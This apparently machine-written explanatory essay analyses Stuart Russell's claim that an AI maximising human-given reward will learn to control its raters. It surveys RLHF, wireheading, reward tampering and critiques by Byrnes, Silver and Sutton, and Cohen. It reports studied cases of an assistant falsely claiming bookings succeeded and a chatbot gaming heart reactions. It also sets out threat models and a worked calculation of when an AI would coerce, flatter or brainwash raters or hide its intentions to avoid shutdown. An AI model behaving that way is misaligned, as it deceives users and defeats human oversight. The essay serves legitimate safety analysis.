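# Russell's argument that an AI rewarded by humans will learn to control them

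## How an AI is given rewards, and by whom

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer system tries something, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots and, more recently, chatbots, where people supply much of the scoring. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a capable system that maximises a score given by humans will work out how to control them, so human scoring does not make such a system safe.

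### The learning set-up

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward signal. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward signal is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it learns a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the temperature is below 70°F.

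Actions often have delayed effects, so the next reward alone is a poor guide. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the case of a drone that serves network users on the ground and is running low on battery. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns the most now, but flying off to recharge may earn more over the whole mission. The agent therefore maximises a total over time:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], with the sum running over t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

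Here π is the policy, and J(π) is the expected total reward from following it. The reward signal at step t is rₜ, and T is the number of steps in an episode, such as one game or one mission. Σ adds up the rewards over those steps, and the expectation E averages over chance in the environment and in the policy's choices. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ close to 1 rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones.

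In the formula, rₜ is whatever number the agent receives, whether or not the room is warm or the user is well served. Designers hope that this number matches the true reward, meaning how good the outcome really is by the standard of the person the agent should serve. A signal maximiser is an agent that chooses its actions for the total reward signal it expects them to bring, so it has no reason to prefer one way of raising the number to another. Training only makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so whether it produces signal maximisers is a separate question.

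### Three sources of reward

The simplest source of reward is a program, which requires human judgement only when someone writes it. In the board game Go, a few lines of code can score the final position and return 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat elite human players, learned partly by playing against itself for rewards of this kind. Developers of language models now do something similar with mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer or run the tests.

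Few of the things people want from a chatbot have such a check. No program can certify that a letter of condolence is tactful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with a learned model of human ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the standard recipe at OpenAI. Their raters, the humans whose judgements produce the reward signal, were mainly a team of 40 contractors. The recipe has three steps:

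1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a language model built to continue text, to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers the contractors would prefer.
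3. The language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards higher scores. No human rated anything in this step.

A common way to fit a reward model is to turn the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. If answers A and B score a and b, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model of this kind to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

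Lambert describes how RLHF differs from textbook reinforcement learning. An episode is usually one prompt and one answer, the answer does not determine the next prompt, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Developers also subtract a penalty and maximise E[r] − β·D, where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. They need the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters, and a language model optimised too hard against it ends up exploiting its errors.

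A live human can also send the reward signal. In some early experiments, a person watched an agent and scored its actions in real time. Today the person is more likely to be a user clicking a thumbs-up button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Meta has tried training its chatbot, Meta AI, on the heart reactions that users leave on roughly one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction carried. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a moderate weight received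 9.7% more hearts than the one with no weight, and the version with a heavy weight received 28% more. Both heart-trained versions scored somewhat worse on Meta's own measures of helpfulness and safety. These goals conflict partly because users seldom leave a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right.

"Source of reward" can mean the human who sends the signal or the human whose preferences the signal is about. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up is both, but OpenAI's contractors rated answers meant for other people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers.

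### The reward process as a chain

Between an outcome and the number that reaches the agent lies a physical sequence of events, the reward process. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended, and study how the process that should connect them can fail. With a human rater the process has four links:

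outcome → what the rater sees → what the rater judges → the number recorded

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that shows all four. A chat assistant books flights and other tickets through a software tool, but the tool returns an error. The customer reads the assistant's messages but cannot see its tool calls (the commands it sends to the booking system and the replies that come back). A second language model plays the customer and gives thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, which the researchers use to retrain the assistant over several rounds.

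Customers tended to mark the assistant down when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the customer out of the trip, asking whether New York was a good idea in such weather, and sometimes it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. An honest reply and a false one compare as follows at each step of the chain.

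| Link | Assistant reports the error | Assistant claims success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No ticket | No ticket |
| What the customer sees | A message about a failed booking | A message confirming the booking |
| What the customer judges | The assistant was no help | The assistant did its job |
| Number recorded | 0 | 1 |

The outcome is equally bad in both columns, and the false message arguably lowers the true reward, since the customer no longer knows to book elsewhere. Yet the false message receives a higher reward signal. These customers were simulated. A real traveller would discover the truth at the airport at the latest, but the thumbs-up would already be in the training data. The trick doesn't depend on a gullible customer, because, as Williams and colleagues observe, no user can see everything an assistant does.

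### Wireheading

The classic demonstration that a reward signal can occur without the thing it normally indicates used rats. Olds and Milner showed in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that electric current in certain parts of the brain acts as a reward. They had set out to study something else. Norgren, a former graduate student in Olds's laboratory, recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015) that Olds was new to the surgery and put his first electrode in the forebrain, well away from the midbrain site he was aiming for. The rat then kept returning to wherever it had been on the table top when Olds switched on the current. Olds and Milner moved on to a box in which the rat could turn on the current by pressing a bar.

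*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the experiments that followed. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats running for food after 24 hours without it. A later review, *Dopamine and Beyond*, notes that rats will choose the stimulation over food and water. The effect depended on where the electrode was. Animals with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down over a long session, as if sated, and at a minority of sites rats avoided the current altogether.

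Further work led Olds to suggest that the current excites cells that normally carry the rewarding effect of food or sex. If so, the pedal produced the signal without the food or sex. Wireheading, a word from science fiction that Russell applies to machines, means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was there to reward. The parallel is imperfect, because a machine would have to find or build its own means of control, while the rat only had to stumble on the wire and pedal that the experimenters had installed.

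### Gaming and tampering

Wireheading is an extreme case of a wider problem, whose forms differ in what happens to the reward process. In reward gaming, an AI scores well by exploiting a flaw in the process without changing the process itself. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on users' heart reactions, did this. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and under heavy optimisation the model began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues say the farewells artificially boosted positive reactions, and they countered the behaviour by balancing hearts against the chatbot's other training objectives. The model changed neither the users nor the heart button. The flaw was in the judgement link of the chain, where a heart that means a warm goodbye counts as praise for the answer.

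Reward tampering means scoring well by altering the process that determines the reward. The crudest form is changing the recorded reward directly. Some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a hypothetical agent, if capable enough, could use it to set its own score. A flight assistant with write access to the ratings database could likewise change its own ratings. An agent can also tamper with the information used to calculate the reward. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

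Feedback tampering is a form of reward tampering in which the AI alters the rater or the rater's feedback. Everitt and colleagues cite a hypothesis from Russell that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes. If so, the tampering happens at the judgement link, inside the user.

The same researchers also built the problem in miniature. An agent on a grid should push diamonds, and no rocks, into a goal area. At each step its reward signal is

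(d × number of diamonds in the area) + (k × number of rocks in the area)

where d and k are each either +1 or −1. The starting values are wrong and reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them to d = +1 and k = −1. But d and k are also tiles on the floor, and stepping on a tile flips its sign. The policy with the highest total is to make both values +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds alike. An area with one diamond and two rocks now pays 3 per step, where the user's rule would pay −1.

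Everitt and colleagues would call tampering an "instrumental goal" here. An agent has this goal only if it can tamper and doing so raises the reward signal it observes. They show that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have such a goal, and they propose designs that remove it.

### An answer written to please

When a computer program determines the reward, the line between gaming and tampering is fairly clear, because one can check whether the code has changed. The line is less clear when a human does the rating. Suppose the flight assistant opens its reply by admiring the customer's choice of destination, and her rating goes up. If she has always had a weakness for compliments, the assistant has exploited an existing flaw without changing how she judges, which is gaming. If the compliment put her in a mood to approve of almost anything, the assistant has altered the rater, which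 is feedback tampering. OpenAI found that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which is consistent with both gaming and tampering.

The formal definitions do not settle which influences on a customer count as tampering. Everitt and colleagues classify an influence as tampering when it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the signal to match the intended task. For the grid they can list those conditions: the agent must not walk around the user or step on the tiles. Nobody has such a list for a customer's mood, and any useful answer changes what the reader believes. Everitt and colleagues also use the terms somewhat inconsistently, saying that reward tampering excludes gaming but later describing tampering with the inputs to a reward function as a kind of gaming. The false booking message falls into this overlap because it leaves the customer's standards and the rating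 button alone, as gaming does, but falsifies the information she uses to judge.

A workable test of whether an assistant has changed its human rater is whether the effect lasts beyond the answer being rated. A compliment that raises one rating and then wears off has not changed her. But if months of flattery teach her to take the assistant's word for everything, she has changed, and she will now approve answers she would once have marked down. The boundary is still unclear, because the months of flattery consist only of such compliments repeated.

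## What Russell claimed

Russell's claim concerns an extreme form of influence over raters, in which a machine controls the people who reward it. He makes the claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on how to keep advanced AI beneficial. He starts from wireheading, recalling the rats that stimulated their own brains and asking whether reinforcement learning could lead a machine to do something similar.

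### AlphaGo and AlphaGo++

Russell's test case is AlphaGo, which seems to have no way to cheat because it can get its +1 reward only by winning. He agrees that AlphaGo cannot wirehead, but he attributes this to the artificial wall between AlphaGo and the rest of the world and to the fact that AlphaGo is not very intelligent. Neither condition need hold for other systems.

AlphaGo's model of the world, which contains only a Go board, keeps it from learning to control its reward. The board has 361 points, each empty or holding a black or white stone, and AlphaGo's only action is to place a stone on an empty point. The model leaves out the computer AlphaGo runs on, the code that decides who has won, and the identity of the opponent, which during training is a version of AlphaGo. In this model, nothing AlphaGo does affects the code that produces the reward. Russell describes such a reward signal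 as coming from "outside the universe".

He then imagines AlphaGo++, which has the same task but something closer to human intelligence. Its route to wireheading runs as follows:

1. AlphaGo++ notices that the board leaves a lot unexplained, such as what "physics" carries out its decisions and where the opponent's moves come from.
2. By experiment, it works out the laws that govern its computer and its own code, much as human scientists worked out the laws of their universe.
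3. It realises that such a computer is hard to explain unless other beings exist.
4. It lays out stones in different patterns to find out whether those beings can interpret them, and in time it communicates with them in a language of patterns.
5. It persuades them to reprogram its reward signal so that it always receives +1.

This trouble is worthwhile because AlphaGo trains by self-play. Russell points out that its opponent improves whenever it does, so AlphaGo wins about 50% of its games however good it becomes. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it averages about 0 per game. After the reprogramming it would average 1 per game, more than it could reach through skill at Go against such an opponent.

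Russell concludes that a sufficiently capable AlphaGo++ will wirehead if its designers built it to maximise the reward signal. An equally capable system built to win at Go would gain nothing from rigging its score. In step 5 of the story, Russell does not explain what AlphaGo++ could convey with black and white stones that would make an engineer rewrite the code.

### When people send the reward

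A program sends AlphaGo++ its reward, and people matter only because they can edit that program. Russell thinks the problem is more serious when people send the reward themselves. If developers try to teach an AI to behave well by having humans give it feedback, he writes, the "inevitable result" is that the system "works out how to control the humans" and forces them to give it "maximal positive rewards at all times".

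His reason is that reinforcement learning works well as long as the agent can never modify the process that generates its reward. When that process is a human rater, the machine's actions can affect her because she inhabits the same universe. AlphaGo++ first had to discover that anyone was there, whereas a chatbot exchanges messages with its users from the start.

Russell accepts the objection that a machine that extorts its own praise is only deluding itself, but he replies that the delusion follows logically from how researchers define reinforcement learning, because a forced reward signal adds as much to the machine's total reward as an earned one.

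Russell also doesn't expect a simple ban to work. The logician Moshe Vardi had suggested giving a robot the goal of fetching coffee without disabling its own off-switch. Russell answers that the robot could obey and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. His "loophole principle" says that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, humans will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. He compares the task to writing tax law without loopholes, which people have failed to do for thousands of years. The principle also applies to rules against manipulating raters, since a machine forbidden to threaten them could bribe them, and one forbidden to do either could flatter them.

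Two pages after the word "inevitable", Russell is more cautious about attributing purposes to machines. AlphaGo will take a winning move when the end of the game is near. But if it calculates that the opponent can force a win, it plays more or less at random instead of trying the trickiest move in the hope of a mistake. Russell therefore calls it an oversimplification to say that AlphaGo has the purpose of winning, and prefers to say that it came out of an imperfect training process in which winning was the reward. In his view, discussions that assume a robot has some purpose can build intuition, but they cannot lead to theorems about real machines. By that standard, the AlphaGo++ story is an aid to intuition, because it assumes a machine whose purpose is to maximise its reward signal.

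### The 2017 version

Russell had published a milder version of the claim two years earlier. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he asks whether people could align a robot with their values by supplying its reward signal directly. He answers "Unfortunately not!" and gives two reasons.

One problem is that people may be unable to put an accurate number on the true reward, even for an event they have just experienced. Two examples Russell uses to explain rewards illustrate this. In backgammon, the rules set the reward, which is between −192 and +192 at the end of the game and 0 before that. For someone enjoying a garden, smelling a rose has a positive reward, but smelling it a hundred times in a row does not. No rules set the gardener's rewards, and she might struggle to put numbers on them herself. This problem would arise even with a machine that never tried to influence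 anyone.

The other reason, which he repeated in the book, is that the human and the robot are parts of the same environment, so the robot can maximise its reward by modifying the human so that she always gives the highest score. In Russell's notation, R(s, a, s′) is the true reward when action a takes the world from state s to state s′. The textbook theory assumes that the agent receives this number. With a human rater, the agent receives the number she enters, which it can raise by influencing her even if R stays the same or falls.

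In 2017 Russell wrote only that the robot *can* do this, whereas in his 2019 book he called the result inevitable. He also wrote in 2017 of the robot modifying the human, but in the book he described the machine forcing her. A rater who gives top marks under threat still knows that the work is bad, but a modified rater might sincerely approve of it, so asking her would not reveal the problem. Russell didn't specify a method in either passage.

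In his slides for a talk called *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell leaves the human out of this part of the argument. He says that rewards in a real problem come from the environment, so the agent hijacks whatever mechanism generates them. He blames this on the mathematical framework, which treats reward signals as actual rewards.

### Which "source of reward" Russell rejects

Russell warns against making humans the source of the reward signal, and the first principle of his 2017 essay is that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values. These positions are compatible because "source of reward" has two senses. Russell opposes having humans send a number that the machine maximises, but he still thinks the machine should serve their preferences.

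Suppose a woman has a robot look after her garden and scores its work every evening. If the robot's goal is the highest total score, threatening her is one way to reach it. If its goal is a garden she would really like, her score matters only as information about what she likes, and threatening her would make that information worthless. In both cases she gives the scores and decides what counts as a good garden, and only the robot's goal differs. Russell's remedy relies on this difference by treating a rating as evidence about the true reward.

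The distinction also shows why replacing the woman with an automatic scorer would not be enough. AlphaGo++ gets its reward from a program and still tampers with it. Russell's objection applies to any source of reward that the machine can influence, and humans are a special case because a machine that works for people can hardly avoid influencing them.

### Earlier statements of the idea

Russell does not present the idea as his own. In the notes to *Human Compatible*, he credits Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau with a first mathematical treatment in 2011 of how wireheading occurs in reinforcement learning agents. His 2017 essay cites a 2014 article by Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard on the same problem.

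Daniel Dewey had also made the general case in 2011, in *Learning What to Value*, which considers machines far more intelligent than people. He argued that in the real world reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards, and that this goal does not match human goals. He proposed instead agents that learn what to value from evidence, which is close to the remedy Russell later adopted.

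Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an agent with a person in its reward loop has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* listed wireheading among the usual reasons critics call reinforcement learning inherently unsafe. Russell's claim is stronger than that of Amodei and colleagues because he said such an agent would inevitably learn to control people, not just that it had an incentive to do so.

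### Silver and Sutton's plan

Prominent researchers still propose to steer powerful reinforcement learners with human feedback. Two of them are David Silver, a leading researcher on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is running out of useful human data and will have to learn mainly from its own experience. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

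Silver and Sutton want to change what the reward measures. In most current training, they write, an expert judges whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would instead use "grounded" rewards, which reflect the actual consequences of what the agent does. For example, a person who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and an assistant can use the report to choose better recipes.

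No single measurement captures everything a user might want, so the plan has two levels:

- At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward calculated from measurements of the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If she asks to learn Spanish, it might be her exam results.
- At the upper level, the system adjusts that calculation to raise the user's own feedback, such as how satisfied she reports being.

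Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in the upper level. Philosophers have long imagined a machine that turns the planet into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Silver and Sutton say that in their design, signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

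Silver and Sutton's plan partly addresses Russell's worry that people misjudge rewards, because someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than someone who has only read the recipe. It does not address his other worry, that an AI rewarded by humans will learn to control them. Silver and Sutton say some grounded rewards would come from "humans that are part of the agent's environment", which is where Russell says the trouble begins. They also want agents to pursue goals over months or years, and such an agent could gain by changing its user early on to get better ratings later. In a footnote, they say one could even treat human feedback as the agent's single overall reward, with the measurements serving only as a means to it. Russell says that arrangement must end in control of the humans.

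### Byrnes's criticism

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this objection within weeks. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learners, but says nobody knows how to make such systems care about people.

Byrnes begins with their own examples. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach her fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise by threatening to kill her. An agent rewarded for her Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner. He argues that making human feedback part of the reward does not help, since the agent can then score higher by forcing the user to give positive feedback. Silver suggested on a DeepMind podcast that a system could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness. Byrnes replies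 that such a system could gain by forcing or modifying people to show more happiness and less distress. Like Russell in 2017, he writes that the agent *can* do these things, without calling them inevitable.

Byrnes also considers the two-level design. As he reads it, the user has something like a "good" button and a "bad" button, and a small learning system uses her presses to set the weights on, say, a hundred measurements. Choosing the weights well doesn't help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour once a capable agent maximises it. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". His argument depends on the assumption that all the options are bad, which he supports with examples but does not prove. He challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function that would make an AI support human well-being, and promises to show how an agent could exploit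 it. Yet he thinks a safe reward function probably exists and that nobody has found it.

Silver and Sutton's strongest reply is that developers can correct the reward by trial and error. Developers already train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result. Byrnes accepts that this works today and expects it to go on working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, for instance by hiding what it intends until nobody can switch it off. They therefore disagree partly about whether people will notice the problem while they can still change the reward.

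Russell does not apply this argument to the chatbots of 2025. He thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitating human text, so their apparent kindness is some evidence that they really do behave well. He expects apparent kindness to stop being reassuring in agents that learn mainly from reward.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on the social network X, and Byrnes responded there. Since then, both researchers Byrnes criticised have started companies to pursue their approach. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is also an investor. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former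 student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The research programme therefore has money and staff, but this doesn't establish that either company will use human feedback as its agents' overall reward. Byrnes has continued to argue his position, and in December 2025 he called for a new field of research on designing reward functions.

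## The argument, premise by premise

Russell gives his argument in a few sentences and does not number its steps. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The system chooses its actions for the reward signal they bring.
2. A human in the system's environment produces that signal.
3. The system knows this, or can learn it.
4. The system can influence that human.
5. Controlling the human brings more total reward than honest work.

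Therefore the system will seek to control the human.

Premise 5 is not quite enough to establish the conclusion, because controlling humans must earn more reward than every alternative, not just more than honest work. If a system has access to the file that holds the ratings, editing the file might be easier than controlling the rater. Russell would then be wrong about how the system gets its reward, but still right that the design is dangerous.

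### Design choices and predictions

Whether humans score the AI (premise 2) depends on how developers design the system. The premise clearly holds when a user presses a thumbs-up button. It holds less directly in RLHF, because the language model trains against a reward model and can influence the human raters only if the developers ask them for more ratings.

Premise 1, that the machine aims at the reward signal, is a design choice in Russell's version, because he discusses machines built to maximise that signal. Silver and Sutton's option of making human feedback an agent's overall reward comes close to such a design. For a chatbot that has simply been trained with reinforcement learning, premise 1 is a prediction about what the training produced, and researchers disagree about whether it is true.

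Premises 3 and 4 are predictions that the system will know about the rater and be able to influence her, although developers can affect both abilities by limiting what the system sees and does. Everitt and colleagues see no principled reason why an advanced learner could not find ways to tamper with its reward, since humans can see how tampering would increase it. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system whose outputs barely affect people will probably have no incentive to change them, but one that can influence people easily will often have that incentive.

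Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, had raised the possibility of control in 2005. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter discussed how AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, may increase that reward by manipulating or threatening them. Russell needs premise 5 to show that such an AI will do this, not just that it may.

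### When control pays

Premise 5 compares two totals, and an example with made-up numbers shows what the comparison depends on.

Suppose a human rater scores a system's work from 0 to 1 in every round, and the system has T rounds left. Honest work earns q = 0.8 a round. An attempt to control the rater takes k = 50 rounds, during which the system earns nothing. It succeeds with probability p = 0.9, and the system then earns 1 in every remaining round. If it fails, people switch the system off and it earns 0. The expected totals are:

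- honest work: qT
- attempt at control: p(T − k)

Control pays if p(T − k) > qT, which rearranges to T(p − q) > pk. When p is no greater than q, no value of T satisfies this. When p is greater than q, control pays if

T > pk / (p − q) = (0.9 × 50) / (0.9 − 0.8) = 450

With 300 rounds left, honest work earns a total reward of 240 and an attempt at control earns 225, so a system that maximises its reward signal stays honest. With 1,000 rounds left, the totals are 800 and 855, so it tries to take control. The number of remaining rounds at which it switches changes a lot when one of the other numbers in the example changes.

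| Change to the example | Control pays if T exceeds |
|---|---|
| None (p = 0.9, q = 0.8, k = 50) | 450 |
| Success more likely, p = 0.99 | about 260 |
| Success less likely, p = 0.85 | 850 |
| Success less likely still, p = 0.8 | never |
| Honest work pays worse, q = 0.5 | about 112 |
| Honest work pays better, q = 0.9 | never |
| A quicker attempt, k = 5 | 45 |
| A slower attempt, k = 500 | 4,500 |

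A system that already earns 0.8 a round can gain only 0.2 a round by taking control, and it risks losing the 0.8, so even an 80% chance of success is not enough, however long the horizon. Rewarding honest work generously and reliably therefore gives some protection.

Discounting can also remove the incentive to seek control. If the run has no end and the discount factor is γ, honest work is worth q/(1 − γ). An attempt at control is worth pγᵏ/(1 − γ), since its rewards start k rounds late. The attempt is worth more only if pγᵏ > q, which in the example requires γ above about 0.9976. At γ = 0.99, a reward 50 rounds away counts for 0.605 of an immediate one. Leaving out the common factor 1/(1 − γ), the attempt is then worth 0.9 × 0.605, or about 0.54, compared with 0.8 for honest work. At γ = 0.999, the attempt is worth about 0.86, which is more than honest work.

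Other changes to the example strengthen the case for seeking control. The example assumes that a failed attempt gets the system shut down for good, but people might correct it and put it back to work at 0.8 a round. A 10% chance of success then justifies an attempt if more than 2,050 rounds remain. If the attempt also takes no time, any chance of success justifies it, however many rounds remain. A compliment comes close to meeting both conditions, since it takes one sentence and wouldn't get a chatbot shut down, whereas threats and break-ins take preparation and risk a shutdown. On these assumptions, a signal maximiser would start influencing its rater in small ways long before it tried coercion.

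Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), warn that an AI trying to preserve itself might act against people without being sure of success if it knew that a new version would soon replace it. If the replacement in the example arrives after 100 rounds, honest work brings only 80. If control would let the system go on collecting rewards until round 1,000, a 10% chance of success gives an expected reward of 0.1 × 950 = 95, which is more than honest work brings. This assumes that the system counts rewards it would receive after its planned replacement.

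Russell's word "inevitable" is therefore too strong for systems in general, because it is wrong for a system that is likely to be caught, has little time left or discounts the future steeply. It is more defensible as a claim about what happens in the limit of increasing capability. As a system becomes more capable, p should approach 1 and k should approach 0, so the threshold pk/(p − q) shrinks towards 0 as long as honest work earns less than the maximum reward. This assumes that safeguards stay fixed while the system improves. If they improve as fast as the system does, p need not rise.

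In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes describes how an AI might change from honesty to control if its builders have made it want a human to press a button. In his example, the owner gives the AI an account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from it. She will first wait a year while lawyers and accountants look for foul play. Byrnes expects the AI to work hard for her, and honestly enough to pass the checks, until it can brainwash her or steal the button, which he then expects it to do. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that a bargain between people and a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI could take over.

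In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Byrnes quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to design rewards that would always make cooperation the better choice for an AI. He imagines an AI that values secret numerical keys, which people hand over one at a time. The next key is worth 99% of everything the AI could ever gain, the one after it 99% of the remainder, and so on. People destroy the keys if the AI tries to seize them. Suppose rebellion carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next key, and cooperation less than 1%. Even if rebellion secured all the later keys, the AI's expected gain would be at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802 of its maximum, compared with more than 0.99 from continued cooperation.

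Bostrom himself acknowledged that the AI might doubt people would give it the reward, since they could change their minds, raise their standards or fall ill, and that these risks together could exceed the risk of trying to seize control. Byrnes adds that some details of the scheme would not work because developers don't know how to give an AI a chosen goal of this sort.

### The box and the camera

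Premise 1 assumes that the system seeks the reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give a reason to expect this of advanced agents in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that an agent initially uncertain about what its reward represents may conclude that its goal is to obtain the signal itself, a conclusion that no observation could disprove. Cohen explains the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He was then a doctoral student at Oxford, about to start a research post with Russell at Berkeley.

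The example that carries the argument deliberately leaves out the fallible rater. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn to improve the world. It has no ready-made model of the world, however, so it must work out from experience where its reward comes from. Two hypotheses are:

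- the box hypothesis: the reward equals the number the box displays;
- the camera hypothesis: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

While nothing comes between the box and the camera, these numbers are the same, so the agent cannot learn which hypothesis is true from any amount of ordinary experience. But it can easily test them by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and putting the paper in front of the lens.

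| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in front of the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The result refutes the box hypothesis as a prediction of reward but is consistent with the camera hypothesis. A further experiment on the wiring could refute the camera hypothesis too, but only in favour of one that identifies reward with something closer to the agent, such as the number sent down the wire. No experiment can refute the hypothesis that reward is whatever number the agent receives, because every reward the agent observes is a number it has received.

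One of the interviewers suggests putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen asks how the designers would tell it. Suppose they press a button whenever a reward is false. The agent can then adopt the slightly longer hypothesis that the reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button, which also fits all the data. He concedes that enough complications of this kind might make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and says he would like researchers to look into it.

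An earlier theorem helps to show what the experiment does and does not establish. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that wants the true reward but observes only a reward signal that may be corrupt. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives the maximum reading. The robot could suspect the shower reading, but it could equally suspect the reading it gets for baking cakes. With some invented numbers, these two worlds look identical to the robot:

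| Activity | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward, world A | True reward, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking cakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A the shower reading is false, and in world B the cake reading is false. Each activity's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so an activity that does well in one world does badly in the other. The proof constructs such a mirror world for every possible world. It follows that, if any kind of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst agent imaginable. Designers can avoid this result only by adding information, for example by guaranteeing that the signal is accurate whenever the robot is back in the laboratory and limiting how many other situations can be corrupt. Even then, Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that reasons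 carefully about corruption can still do almost as badly as possible.

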